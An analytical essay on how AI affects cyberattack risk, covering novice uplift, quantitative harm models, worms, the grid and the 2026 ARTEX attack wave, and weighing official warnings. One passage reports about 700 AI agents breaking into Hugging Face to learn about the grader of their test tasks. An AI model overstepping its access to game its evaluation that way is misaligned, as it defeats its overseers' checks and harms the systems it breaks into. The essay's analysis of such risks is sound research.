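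Lewis's argument mostly still holds now that attackers can use AI, because it concerns what terrorists want, and lowering the cost of a cyberattack doesn't make it more frightening. The argument is weaker in another respect, because hospitals, fuel pipelines and payment systems depend on computers far more than they did in 2002, and fewer of them can go back to paper. If Lewis was right about motives, a group that acquires a capable model may still prefer to use it for something other than cyberattacks. The best-known uses of AI by Islamic State supporters are for propaganda, such as the artificial newsreaders in their 2024 videos. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 832 accounts belonged to a terrorist.

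Concern about terrorists therefore rests far more on what they could do than on evidence of what they have done. The concern is reasonable where one successful attack would be terrible, but it gives little reason to expect many attacks.

### Hostile states

The most capable states already had the skill to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, but their specialists were scarce and could work on only so many targets at once. The 2025 espionage campaign suggests that AI eases this limit by letting one operator supervise agents in many networks. These states already have everything else an operation needs, so they can use a better model immediately.

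American restrictions do little to stop the strongest attackers. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems have formidable coding and agentic abilities. It notes that the developers release these systems with open weights, which makes them available to every other government too.

States with few specialists may gain relatively more. They could already buy spyware or hire contractors, but a seller can refuse a customer or cut off support under pressure from its own government. A downloaded model removes that dependence. It does not provide every capability that RAND's higher levels require, such as intercepting communications or placing an agent inside a company, but many governments already have some of these capabilities.

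North Korea shows how AI can replace training. It has long sent workers abroad, or had them pose as foreigners online, to earn money as programmers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of these workers were using Claude to get and keep jobs at large American companies, although they seemed unable to write code or professional English without it. This was fraud rather than hacking, but the regime had previously needed years to train people for such jobs.

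State-linked groups were experimenting with AI well before this. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. The companies found little that the groups could not have done without the models.

### Whether novices can do what experts did

The 2018 argument that more people will be able to carry out attacks relies on novices becoming more capable. Most versions of it move quickly from the claim that novices can do more to the different claim that they can do what experts did. Suppose an attack has seven stages and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each one. The novice completes all seven less than 1 percent of the time. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 80 percent, the novice succeeds 21 percent of the time, about 27 times as often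 as before. But an expert with a 95 percent chance at each stage would succeed 70 percent of the time.

A single weak stage can also make the whole attack unlikely to succeed. If the model makes the novice as good as the expert at six stages, but the novice has only a 10 percent chance of completing the last one unnoticed, the attack has about a 7 percent chance of success.

AISI sorts its short tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", according to the experience a person would normally need to solve them. The test involves no novice, so a model's success on an expert task is not evidence that a novice could use it to carry out an attack. The novice would still have to choose the target, recognise a false result and decide what to do when the agent got stuck.

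When Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, it tested whether the model helped people hack. Thirty-one novices and 31 experts from its own staff attempted a hacking challenge with the internet but no AI, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, so any practice effect should have favored the AI condition. But the groups were small, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit. More importantly, the model acted only as an adviser, and it is now more than two years old.

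An agent requires much less skill from its user. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy with no human help, so a novice with the same access and no safeguards in the way could presumably have got the same result by typing in the goal. Anthropic reported a similar case in April 2026, in which engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. However, they were professional engineers at the company that built the model, with far more technical experience than the former salesman who wants the heart-pump designs.

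One attacker outside the laboratory was more like the salesman. In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers described a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker found no new vulnerabilities and relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords. When a network was well defended, the attacker usually gave up and tried an easier one. That worked because the attacker could settle for almost any victim, whereas the salesman has only one company to try.

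## Whether cheaper attacks mean more harm

An attacker who gives up at every well-defended network wastes some money and harms nobody. Cheaper attacks lead to more harm only if enough of the extra attempts succeed against victims with something to lose. The expected harm in a year is a product of four numbers:

*H* = *N* × *m* × *p* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *m* is how many attempts each one makes in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average harm to the victim from a success. *D* can differ greatly from the earlier ratio *c*/*p*, which was the attacker's cost per success. A hospital may lose millions while it restores its systems, even if it pays no ransom.

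Suppose 50 gangs each attempt 200 attacks a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success causes $100,000 of harm. AI then makes attacks so cheap that every gang attempts three times as many.

| Situation | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 5% | $100,000 | $50 million |
| Attempts triple | 600 | 5% | $100,000 | $150 million |
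| Better defence also halves success | 600 | 2.5% | $100,000 | $75 million |
| Gangs also turn to smaller victims | 600 | 2.5% | $60,000 | $45 million |

When attempts triple and the success rate halves, harm rises by half. Defenders would have to cut the success rate to one in sixty to keep harm at $50 million. In the last row, the gangs attack smaller organisations, which cheaper attempts have made worthwhile. They have 750 victims a year instead of 500, but total harm is lower than before AI. A rising number of break-ins is therefore weak evidence of total harm. But a small clinic may find it harder to survive a $60,000 loss than a bank would a $1 million loss.

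Averages can also mislead when newcomers arrive. If 100 novices join the original 50 gangs, the number of attackers triples. But if each novice succeeds in only one of 200 attempts, the novices add 100 successes to the gangs' 500, for a total of 600. Multiplying the new number of attackers by the old average of 10 successes each would give 1,500.

### Nine models of attack

SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2's refusals, has tried to estimate this product for real kinds of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models cover attacks ranging from phishing by hobbyists (level 1 on RAND's scale) to espionage by a state (level 5), including data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure.

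Each model starts from a baseline of the yearly loss expected if attackers had no useful AI. The researchers based this on past cases, police figures and industry data. To estimate an attack's success rate, they split it into tactics from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, estimated the chance that each tactic would work if the one before it had, and multiplied those chances together. They then estimated how each number in the model would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability. They defined ability by the hardest task the AI could complete on either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities from companies' reward programmes.

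No data connect a benchmark score to the number of practising criminals, so the researchers asked experts. They approached 43, and nine agreed. For each risk factor and benchmark task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and answered again. A single risk model could require 50 estimates from each person, so the experts worked on only one, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

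Software turned the answers into probability distributions, drew values from them at random many times and multiplied the draws. The output is a range of possible losses. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the mean of the distribution is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

with the two ends adjusted to fit the expert's stated confidence. If the ends are 100 and 800 and the best guess is 150, the mean is 250. An unlikely extreme can therefore add a lot to the estimated risk.

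With the AI available in October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine models, most of all for hobbyist phishing. They were below it for espionage by the strongest states and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop is an artefact, because Claude often gave a much narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline's. If the range in the example shrank to between 100 and 200 and the best guess stayed the same, the mean would fall from 250 to 150, which would look like a 40 percent drop in risk.

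For the one model that both human experts and Claude estimated, the experts expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight models may therefore be too low. But the experts' estimates may be wrong too. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

No single factor explained most of the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The simulated experts thought that fear of the police and a shortage of infrastructure would limit attempts. The attacks of autumn 2026 don't fit that prediction well, since the clearest change is that attackers try more often.

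The models also leave out any response by defenders. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that every attacker can fully use the AI's dangerous abilities. A model in which attackers improve and defenders don't will nearly always predict more harm, so the increase found in seven of nine cases is weaker evidence than it seems. The method is more useful for locating disagreements, because someone who thinks the ransomware estimate is too high can say which of the four numbers is wrong.

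### Worms

Expected harm is hardest to estimate when one attack could do most of a decade's damage. A *worm* is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti (2026) put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance.

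Both attacks could have been worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had meant to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

The history of these two worms also suggests that developing the exploits is the hardest part of the work. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017. WannaCry followed in May and NotPetya in June, so other people could evidently do the rest of the work quickly once they had the exploits. Halstead and Righetti call these "elite exploits", meaning exploits that spread without any action by the user, let the attacker run commands with high privileges, and work against widely used software. They identify developing such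 exploits as the main technical bottleneck, and most of the experts they surveyed agreed that it was much harder than the other tasks.

Willing attackers may be easier to find. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of systems. Better security then put such attacks out of individuals' reach, and the recent major ones have come from states.

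Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk with a model based on attackers' capability, their willingness and the likely damage, and with a survey of cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good prediction records. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round. Respondents considered a world with no further progress in AI and another in which a study had found that frontier models let 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume that anyone could download these models and that the models had no safeguards.

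If that condition holds, the risk model adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median for total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The study and both groups of respondents gave broadly similar estimates of the size of the risk, but differed on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable middling attackers already were. With so few respondents, the agreement could be partly luck. All of them had also read an early version of the study before answering, which may have drawn their estimates together.

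The answer therefore depends on whether AI has reached the 25 percent mark. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but the forecasters answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. In July 2026, Halstead and Righetti thought AI had not reached the mark, because nobody had released a model like Mythos without strong safeguards, though they could not rule out that such a release would meet it. GLM-5.3, a downloadable model with weak safeguards, has since brought such a release closer. But the mark concerns what a quarter of middling hackers could achieve, which a model's score does not measure. A browser exploit that needs a click from the user would not qualify, because a worm has to spread without one.

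A year without a major attack would not settle whether cheaper attacks mean more harm. Suppose AI has tripled the annual chance of a worm that does $10 billion in damage, from 10 to 30 percent. The chance of six months without one would fall only from 95 to 84 percent.

### The power grid

Some people go further and warn that AI could let attackers black out a country. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe and also published in July 2026, tests that claim by estimating how large an attack would have to be to cause $100 billion in damage. It would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

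Attackers could try to physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off cascading failures and then keep the power from coming back. The obstacle to either approach is organisational rather than a single technical bottleneck like developing an elite exploit. Attackers would need many different skills at once and would have to use them against dozens or hundreds of targets.

Coordinating work on many targets is something that AI agents already do fairly well, so this obstacle is not permanent. But they still have far to go. At the PaperCut agents' rate of 12 complete takeovers in 440 break-ins, an attacker who needed control of 100 networks would have to break into nearly 3,700, and nobody could be allowed to notice before the chosen day. (A group that followed up every break-in might do better.)

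Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions. An AI that let unskilled attackers carry it out would probably pose worse dangers in other fields first. The strongest states may already be able to do it, but outside a war the prospect of retaliation restrains them, and AI does not obviously change that. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look considerably easier and may make a better threshold. This is a sceptical result from an organisation that takes AI risk seriously. A week-long national blackout would take more than a single discovery, whereas the organisation's worm study suggests that one very good exploit might be enough for a disastrous worm.

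### The offence–defence balance

The success rate *p* depends on defenders as much as on attackers, and both can use the same models. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (April 2025) found that AI had influenced defence less than offence. Defenders were using it to detect intrusions but seldom to sort and repair vulnerabilities. At the time, most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research, while phishing and other deception of people were already common. Both attackers and defenders have advanced considerably since then.

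Those who think attackers still have the advantage argue that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, makes this argument in its newsletter, quoting The Hill: "Defenders fix vertically, one device at a time." That description fits a water company with ageing controllers at fifty pumping stations better than it fits a large software maker, which can protect millions of customers with one repair. Richard Horne of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

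Even this much repair work may not stop an attacker who can find many flaws. Suppose defenders fix a share *d* of a program's flaws, and an attacker finds *k* of the original flaws at random. The probability that at least one of the attacker's flaws still works is 1 − *d*ᵏ. If defenders have fixed 90 percent, an attacker who finds only one flaw has a 10 percent chance, while an attacker whose agents find twenty has an 88 percent chance. Defenders would have to fix 99 percent to bring that down to 18 percent.

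Defenders do better if the two sides do not search for flaws at random. An attacker with the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which a defender who looked first has already fixed. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access. In the GovAI survey, the median respondents thought that a four-month head start for vetted defenders would reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted that four months was long enough. A head start also helps only organisations that install the patches, and the typical exposure window is long.

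In their expert consultation of 24 June 2026, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the country on scientific questions, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time, expertise and effort an attack requires (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). Over a longer period, the advantage may pass to defenders. Most organisations now test and repair their systems from time to time. AI could make this work continuous, with the results of finding flaws, patching them, detecting intruders and responding each used to improve the others.

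The Academies' forecast that defenders will eventually gain the advantage depends on investment, better software and faster sharing of information about threats. Co-author Nadya Bliss added that companies will keep putting the release of new capabilities ahead of security unless they have a reason to do otherwise. Restricting access to the best models may give defenders more time, but the Academies expect the capabilities to spread anyway. They don't say when defenders will gain the advantage, so the forecast is hard to test. Another co-author, Paul England, said that the main task was to shorten the period before this happens. How much harm attackers do in the meantime depends on the length of that period as well as on how good the models are.

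### Summer attacks on infrastructure

Several attacks in the summer of 2026 caused or nearly caused physical disruption. The Center for AI Safety reports that Iranian hackers broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days in July. In the same month, attackers hit more than 100 American water facilities, 30 of them in Minnesota. On 19 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against the industrial controllers common in such facilities.

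The link to AI is weaker than this sequence of events suggests. CISA did not say who was responsible, and its warning that hackers use such code does not show that they used it in July. Experts told Axios that the same Iran-backed group was reasonably likely to be behind the attacks in both countries. If so, political conflict could also explain the rise. The economic argument for AI's role is still plausible, because a single water facility serves few people and was hardly worth a skilled hacker's time until software could attack many facilities at once.

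Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-sponsored groups with AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before, mostly using DeepSeek because it is cheap and seldom refuses. This is an estimate of the formula's *m* for attackers who were already active, and it doesn't measure how many of the extra attacks worked.

That summer, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. There was no human attacker; the agents were looking for information about the system that graded their test tasks. Warnings about malicious actors do not cover such a case, but a count of attacks involving AI might well include it.

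### ARTEX and the October wave

The autumn attacks are easier to connect to AI because many of them used the same program, ARTEX. It is an open-source harness for security testing that turns a goal in plain words into commands for AI agents, and it works with almost any model. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer, and criminals and state-backed groups were using it by August. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

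*Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) reports that a wave of attacks had "wreaked havoc" in the two countries by mid-October. The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attributes to ARTEX the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. It also describes an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a maker of software for managing computers, in which the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. Adding these figures together would not measure total harm, because the first counts people whose data was stolen and the second counts attempts that may have failed.

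AI use is well established in these cases. The FBI drew on an analysis that identified which models attacker-controlled ARTEX installations called. Chinese models were the most common, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash family. This suggests that the free harness contributed more to the wave than any large improvement in the models. Amazon's researchers found one operation that stole access keys for AI models and used them to search for more keys at the victims' expense.

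The number of people running ARTEX is much less certain. Researchers counted over 1,600 control consoles open to the internet in early November, and a later count covering June to late November reached 8,427. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that attackers did not run all of them, because researchers and professional testers also use ARTEX. About 90 percent of the 8,427 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program in October. Copies were already circulating by then, and the publicity may have attracted defenders as well as criminals.

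### Japan's breach reports

The best figures for the autumn come from Japan, where the Personal Information Protection Commission counts the cases of unauthorised access that businesses report to it. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) includes enough of the totals to calculate the rest.

| Period | Reported cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
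| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was about fifteen times the previous year's. But it had already nearly doubled between April and August, mostly before anyone could have used ARTEX, so at least part of the rise has another cause.

The count excludes financial and telecommunications firms, which would make it too low. Other factors could exaggerate the jump. A company may report a break-in weeks after it happened, and frightening headlines in October probably led many to check their records. One intrusion at a supplier can also produce a separate report from each of its customers. The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population and includes many people more than once. Six incidents each exposed the data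 of more than 10 million people. The total measures exposure, and nobody yet knows how much fraud or other loss will follow.

The published totals do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest, and no one has published the share that did. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) said only that attackers "are believed" to have begun using it, while Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) described many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools". AI very likely contributed, since ARTEX turned up in attacks on Japanese financial institutions.

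Reporters have also suggested why Japan in particular suffered. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that AI has removed the language barrier that used to protect Japanese companies from foreign hackers. Brundage and colleagues predicted something like this in 2018. It could explain a gradual rise, but not a fivefold jump in the daily rate within a month, because chatbots could write good Japanese years before October 2026. News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise* repeats a simpler explanation from the criminal hacking group Qilin, that Japan has some of the weakest computer security in the world. Qilin has reason to boast, but it also has relevant experience.

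### The FBI's December warning

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning about ARTEX to all tools of its kind. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", as Constantin explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026), so the title does not mean that the attackers have anything beyond the models already described.

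The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were, but it published 102 internet addresses and a list of signs defenders can use to recognise AI agents, based on its investigations and on reports it had received. Agents make decisions faster than people, quickly rewrite requests that fail, and use newly found passwords immediately. ARTEX may also leave the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to a server.

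That label is good evidence when it appears, but an attacker can change it in seconds. Speed is weaker evidence because ordinary scripts are fast too. Quick adaptation to failure is more distinctive, since a script only follows the steps its author wrote. An investigator relying on these signs could mistake some conventional attacks for AI attacks and would miss any agent told to work slowly. People still choose the targets and supervise the work, according to ThreatRoundup.

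Publicity can also lead people to see connections that don't exist. The FBI's November alert came out during a run of failures at Microsoft 365, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, which halted flights nationwide for hours. Stanton (*What is ARTEX?*, 2026) found no evidence linking any of these outages to ARTEX, and officials had traced several to technical faults.

### The "marked rise" in Britain

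The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is based on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported. Martin's (2026) *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* gives no figure for the rise. Faisal's (2026) *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* notes that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for later. The harm from the second kind may not have appeared yet.

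The agency linked the incidents to ARTEX and five similar frameworks. It described these tools as quick, thorough and cheap to run, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Defenders notice noisy attacks that a quieter human might have carried out unseen, and they recognise more ARTEX attacks once they know what to look for. Some of the rise could therefore reflect more detection rather than more attacks, although that would not easily explain the reports of downtime.

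Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual review, officials had said that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the blog post, because the officials were describing newly discovered software flaws, while the attacks in the post used familiar, common weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between two programs. The NCSC added that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. On this evidence, AI has so far increased the number of ordinary attacks more than sophisticated ones.

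The NCSC wrote that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen". That is encouraging, but the agency has seen only the attacks that came to its attention, and organisations with good security had fewer of those to report. Many organisations also neglected basic security long before AI.

An organisation can now expect less time to fix a mistake before an attacker exploits it. Suppose a company has left an access key on a public server, and removing it would take a few minutes. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that an attacker finds the key, the company will probably be safe for decades. If AI agents search so widely that the chance rises to 90 percent, the company will probably lose its data within a year.

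## How other warnings of 2026 compare

Like the NCSC, intelligence services, government ministers, international experts and security firms issued warnings in 2026 that closely resemble the one attributed to Cambridge. Their agreement is good evidence for the conclusion they share if they reached it separately, whether or not the missing report exists, but much weaker evidence if they mostly relied on each other.

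### The warnings side by side

In February, Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for governments. The US Annual Threat Assessment followed on 18 March and reflects the views of the whole US intelligence community, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). In April the British government sent its open letter to business leaders. On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026).

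The NCSC then issued its own warnings in its Annual Review on 3 November and in two blog posts about AI-assisted attacks, published on 24 November and 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the second post in detail. A separate NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead to 2028.

The table also includes Sophos's report as an example from industry. The first row covers the 2018 argument by Brundage and colleagues because the June 2026 Cambridge report has not been found.

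| Warning | Cost, speed and access | Time horizon and confidence | Evidence | Audience and requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge and others, 2018 | Cheaper attacks, open to more people; little on the speed of one attack | Five to ten years; holds if adequate defences do not appear | Published demonstrations, a conference survey | Policymakers and AI researchers: cooperate, prepare for misuse |
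| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February | More speed and scale, less skill needed; effect on the number of attacks unknown | Mainly the present; "strong evidence" of use, uncertain effect | Benchmarks, competitions, companies' reports | Policymakers: limit misuse without hampering defenders |
| US Annual Threat Assessment, March | AI strengthens adversaries' cyber capabilities | Issued every year | Intelligence from all US agencies | The president, Cabinet, policymakers and armed forces |
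| UK open letter, April | AI's hacking ability doubles "every 4 months" | Given as a rate of growth | AISI's tests | Business leaders |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June | Lower barriers, faster and more complex attacks; nothing on price | "Months"; no probabilities | None cited | Executives: five basic security measures |
| NCSC Annual Review, November | More speed, scale and efficiency | To 2028; "highly likely" | Incident counts, case studies | Organisations: invest urgently in resilience |
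| NCSC blog, 24 November | Cheaper, faster and more persistent attacks | Since September; "a marked rise" | Incidents reported in several sectors | Organisations: good basic security |
| NCSC blog, 1 December | Models can find and carry out a complex attack | Similar open models likely during 2027 | AISI's Zero Energy tests | IT teams: expose less, patch within hours |
| Sophos, 2026 | Preparation falls from weeks to days; mostly familiar methods | The present; limited evidence of new types of attack | Customer data, one detailed case | Businesses that buy security products |

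The Five Eyes statement is the closest match to the warning attributed to Cambridge. The agencies published it in the same month and wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster. Somebody may have mistakenly attributed the statement to Cambridge, but the resemblance is the only evidence for this.

### Cost, speed and access

Brundage and colleagues began with the cost of attacks and derived most of their other predictions from it. The Five Eyes agencies instead wrote about "barriers", a word that covers price, skill and infrastructure.

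On 24 November the NCSC said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, largely because they could combine freely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin. (An API reseller sells access to somebody else's AI model.) A week later the NCSC drew on the Zero Energy results, in which the median successful run cost $168. Earlier warnings had no comparable price for an attack on a well-configured network, which may be why they included so little about cost.

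Most of the warnings mention speed, but the evidence for it varies. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that AI was shrinking the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation "ever more quickly". But in VulnCheck's public data for the first half of 2026, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers began exploiting within a month of publication barely changed. The agencies may have had classified evidence of faster exploitation, but they did not say so.

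They also wrote that AI increases the "sophistication" of threats. Richard Horne, who signed the statement as head of the NCSC, said in November that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, Martin reported. An attack can become more sophisticated without using a new method, for instance if a beginner can do what only an expert could do before. But the NCSC found, in its blog of 24 November, that the new tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and Sophos also found mostly familiar methods.

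The evidence for greater sophistication comes mainly from tests. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The NCSC said the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Bengio and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the rise in data and credential theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes, but they also thought that some attackers would be unlikely to attack at all without AI. The shorter warnings do not make this distinction. Suppose the number of thieves rises from 1,000 one year to 1,300 the next, and 40 of the 300 newcomers could not have managed without a model. AI then explains only 13 percent of the increase. Those 40 are enough to support the Cambridge argument that AI widens access, but too few to show that AI is the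 main reason for a crime wave.

The US assessment is mainly about competition between states, so it is weak evidence on whether a beginner can now break into a company. It described AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" and warned that adversaries were using it to increase their military power, cyber capabilities and global influence, according to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*. A think-tank summary, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), lists AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power, and China as America's most prominent competitor.

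The assessment's coverage also changes from year to year. In 2025 the US agencies judged that malign influence activities would "almost certainly" grow in sophistication and volume, a sentence that Bengio and colleagues quoted. The 2026 edition made AI a major theme but left out disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The threat is unlikely to have disappeared in a year, and agencies choose what to warn about partly according to their government's priorities, so the omission is not strong reassurance.

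Europol, the European Union's police agency, was more concerned with criminals. Its 2025 cybercrime assessment described language models mainly as a way to make fraudulent messages more convincing, a much narrower claim than the Cambridge warning that AI makes sophisticated attacks more accessible.

The Five Eyes agencies, like Brundage and colleagues, did not separate the obstacles that criminals, terrorists and states face.

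### What "highly likely" means

British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale for words that express probability. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a government post that sets standards for intelligence analysis, maintains the scale. The NCSC said in its 2025 assessment of AI that it uses the scale for every assessment, judgement or prediction.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
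| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probably | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

In the Annual Review, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, which on the PHIA scale leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance that this will not happen. The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, left out this uncertainty and said in its headline that Britain was "facing" such attacks within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will" in the headline and "likely" in the summary. On the PHIA scale, "likely" is weaker than the NCSC's judgment, and "will" expresses a certainty that the analysts did not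 claim.

A forecast like this takes a long time to test. If the chance of such an attack is the same every month and is 80 to 90 percent over two years, the chance in the first year is 55 to 68 percent. Britain could therefore well reach November 2027 without an attack even if the forecast is sound.

The result will also depend on what counts as "AI-powered malware". Criminals already write malware with AI, so under a loose definition the forecast would come true if just one of them attacked a hospital or a water company with it. A stricter definition would require the malware to use a model while it runs. In February, Bengio and colleagues knew only of experimental examples, which contacted an outside AI service for code to get past antivirus software. The service could cut them off by closing the attacker's account, and capable models were too large to put inside the malware. An attacker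 can avoid depending on such an account by running an open-weight model on a rented server, but defenders can then block the server's address.

The scale can mislead readers who compare words from different years. In 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI would "almost certainly" make elements of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. In 2026, when the evidence was stronger, it wrote that AI was "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. The change in wording does not necessarily mean that the agency became less confident, because the 2026 claim is broader. It is easier for AI to improve some elements of an operation than to make attackers as a whole faster and more numerous.

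*NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thought it highly likely that China intended to do so. This is a judgement about intent, and an actual attack may be much less likely. If the chance of intent is 85 percent, and a state with that intent has a 5 percent chance of acting on it within two years, the chance of an attack in that period is about 4 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but turning a judgement about intent into a forecast requires some estimate of this kind.

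The NCSC was less precise in its blog of 1 December, writing that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British companies' networks, particularly those that do not meet government security standards. "Possible" is not on the scale, and the NCSC did not say how large the proportion might be. Few people would dispute the claim if it meant one network in a thousand, but one in three would be an emergency.

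### Months or years

The Five Eyes agencies wrote in June that "the timeline is not years, it is months." According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said in a speech the same month that attackers would likely be using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028.

The two horizons are compatible if the June statement was about what models could do and the speech was about what attackers would do with them. Models did improve within months, as the Zero Energy results showed, but the effect on attacks took longer to appear. Martin noted in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of patching, and that it was still unclear what the promised "fundamental transformation" would be.

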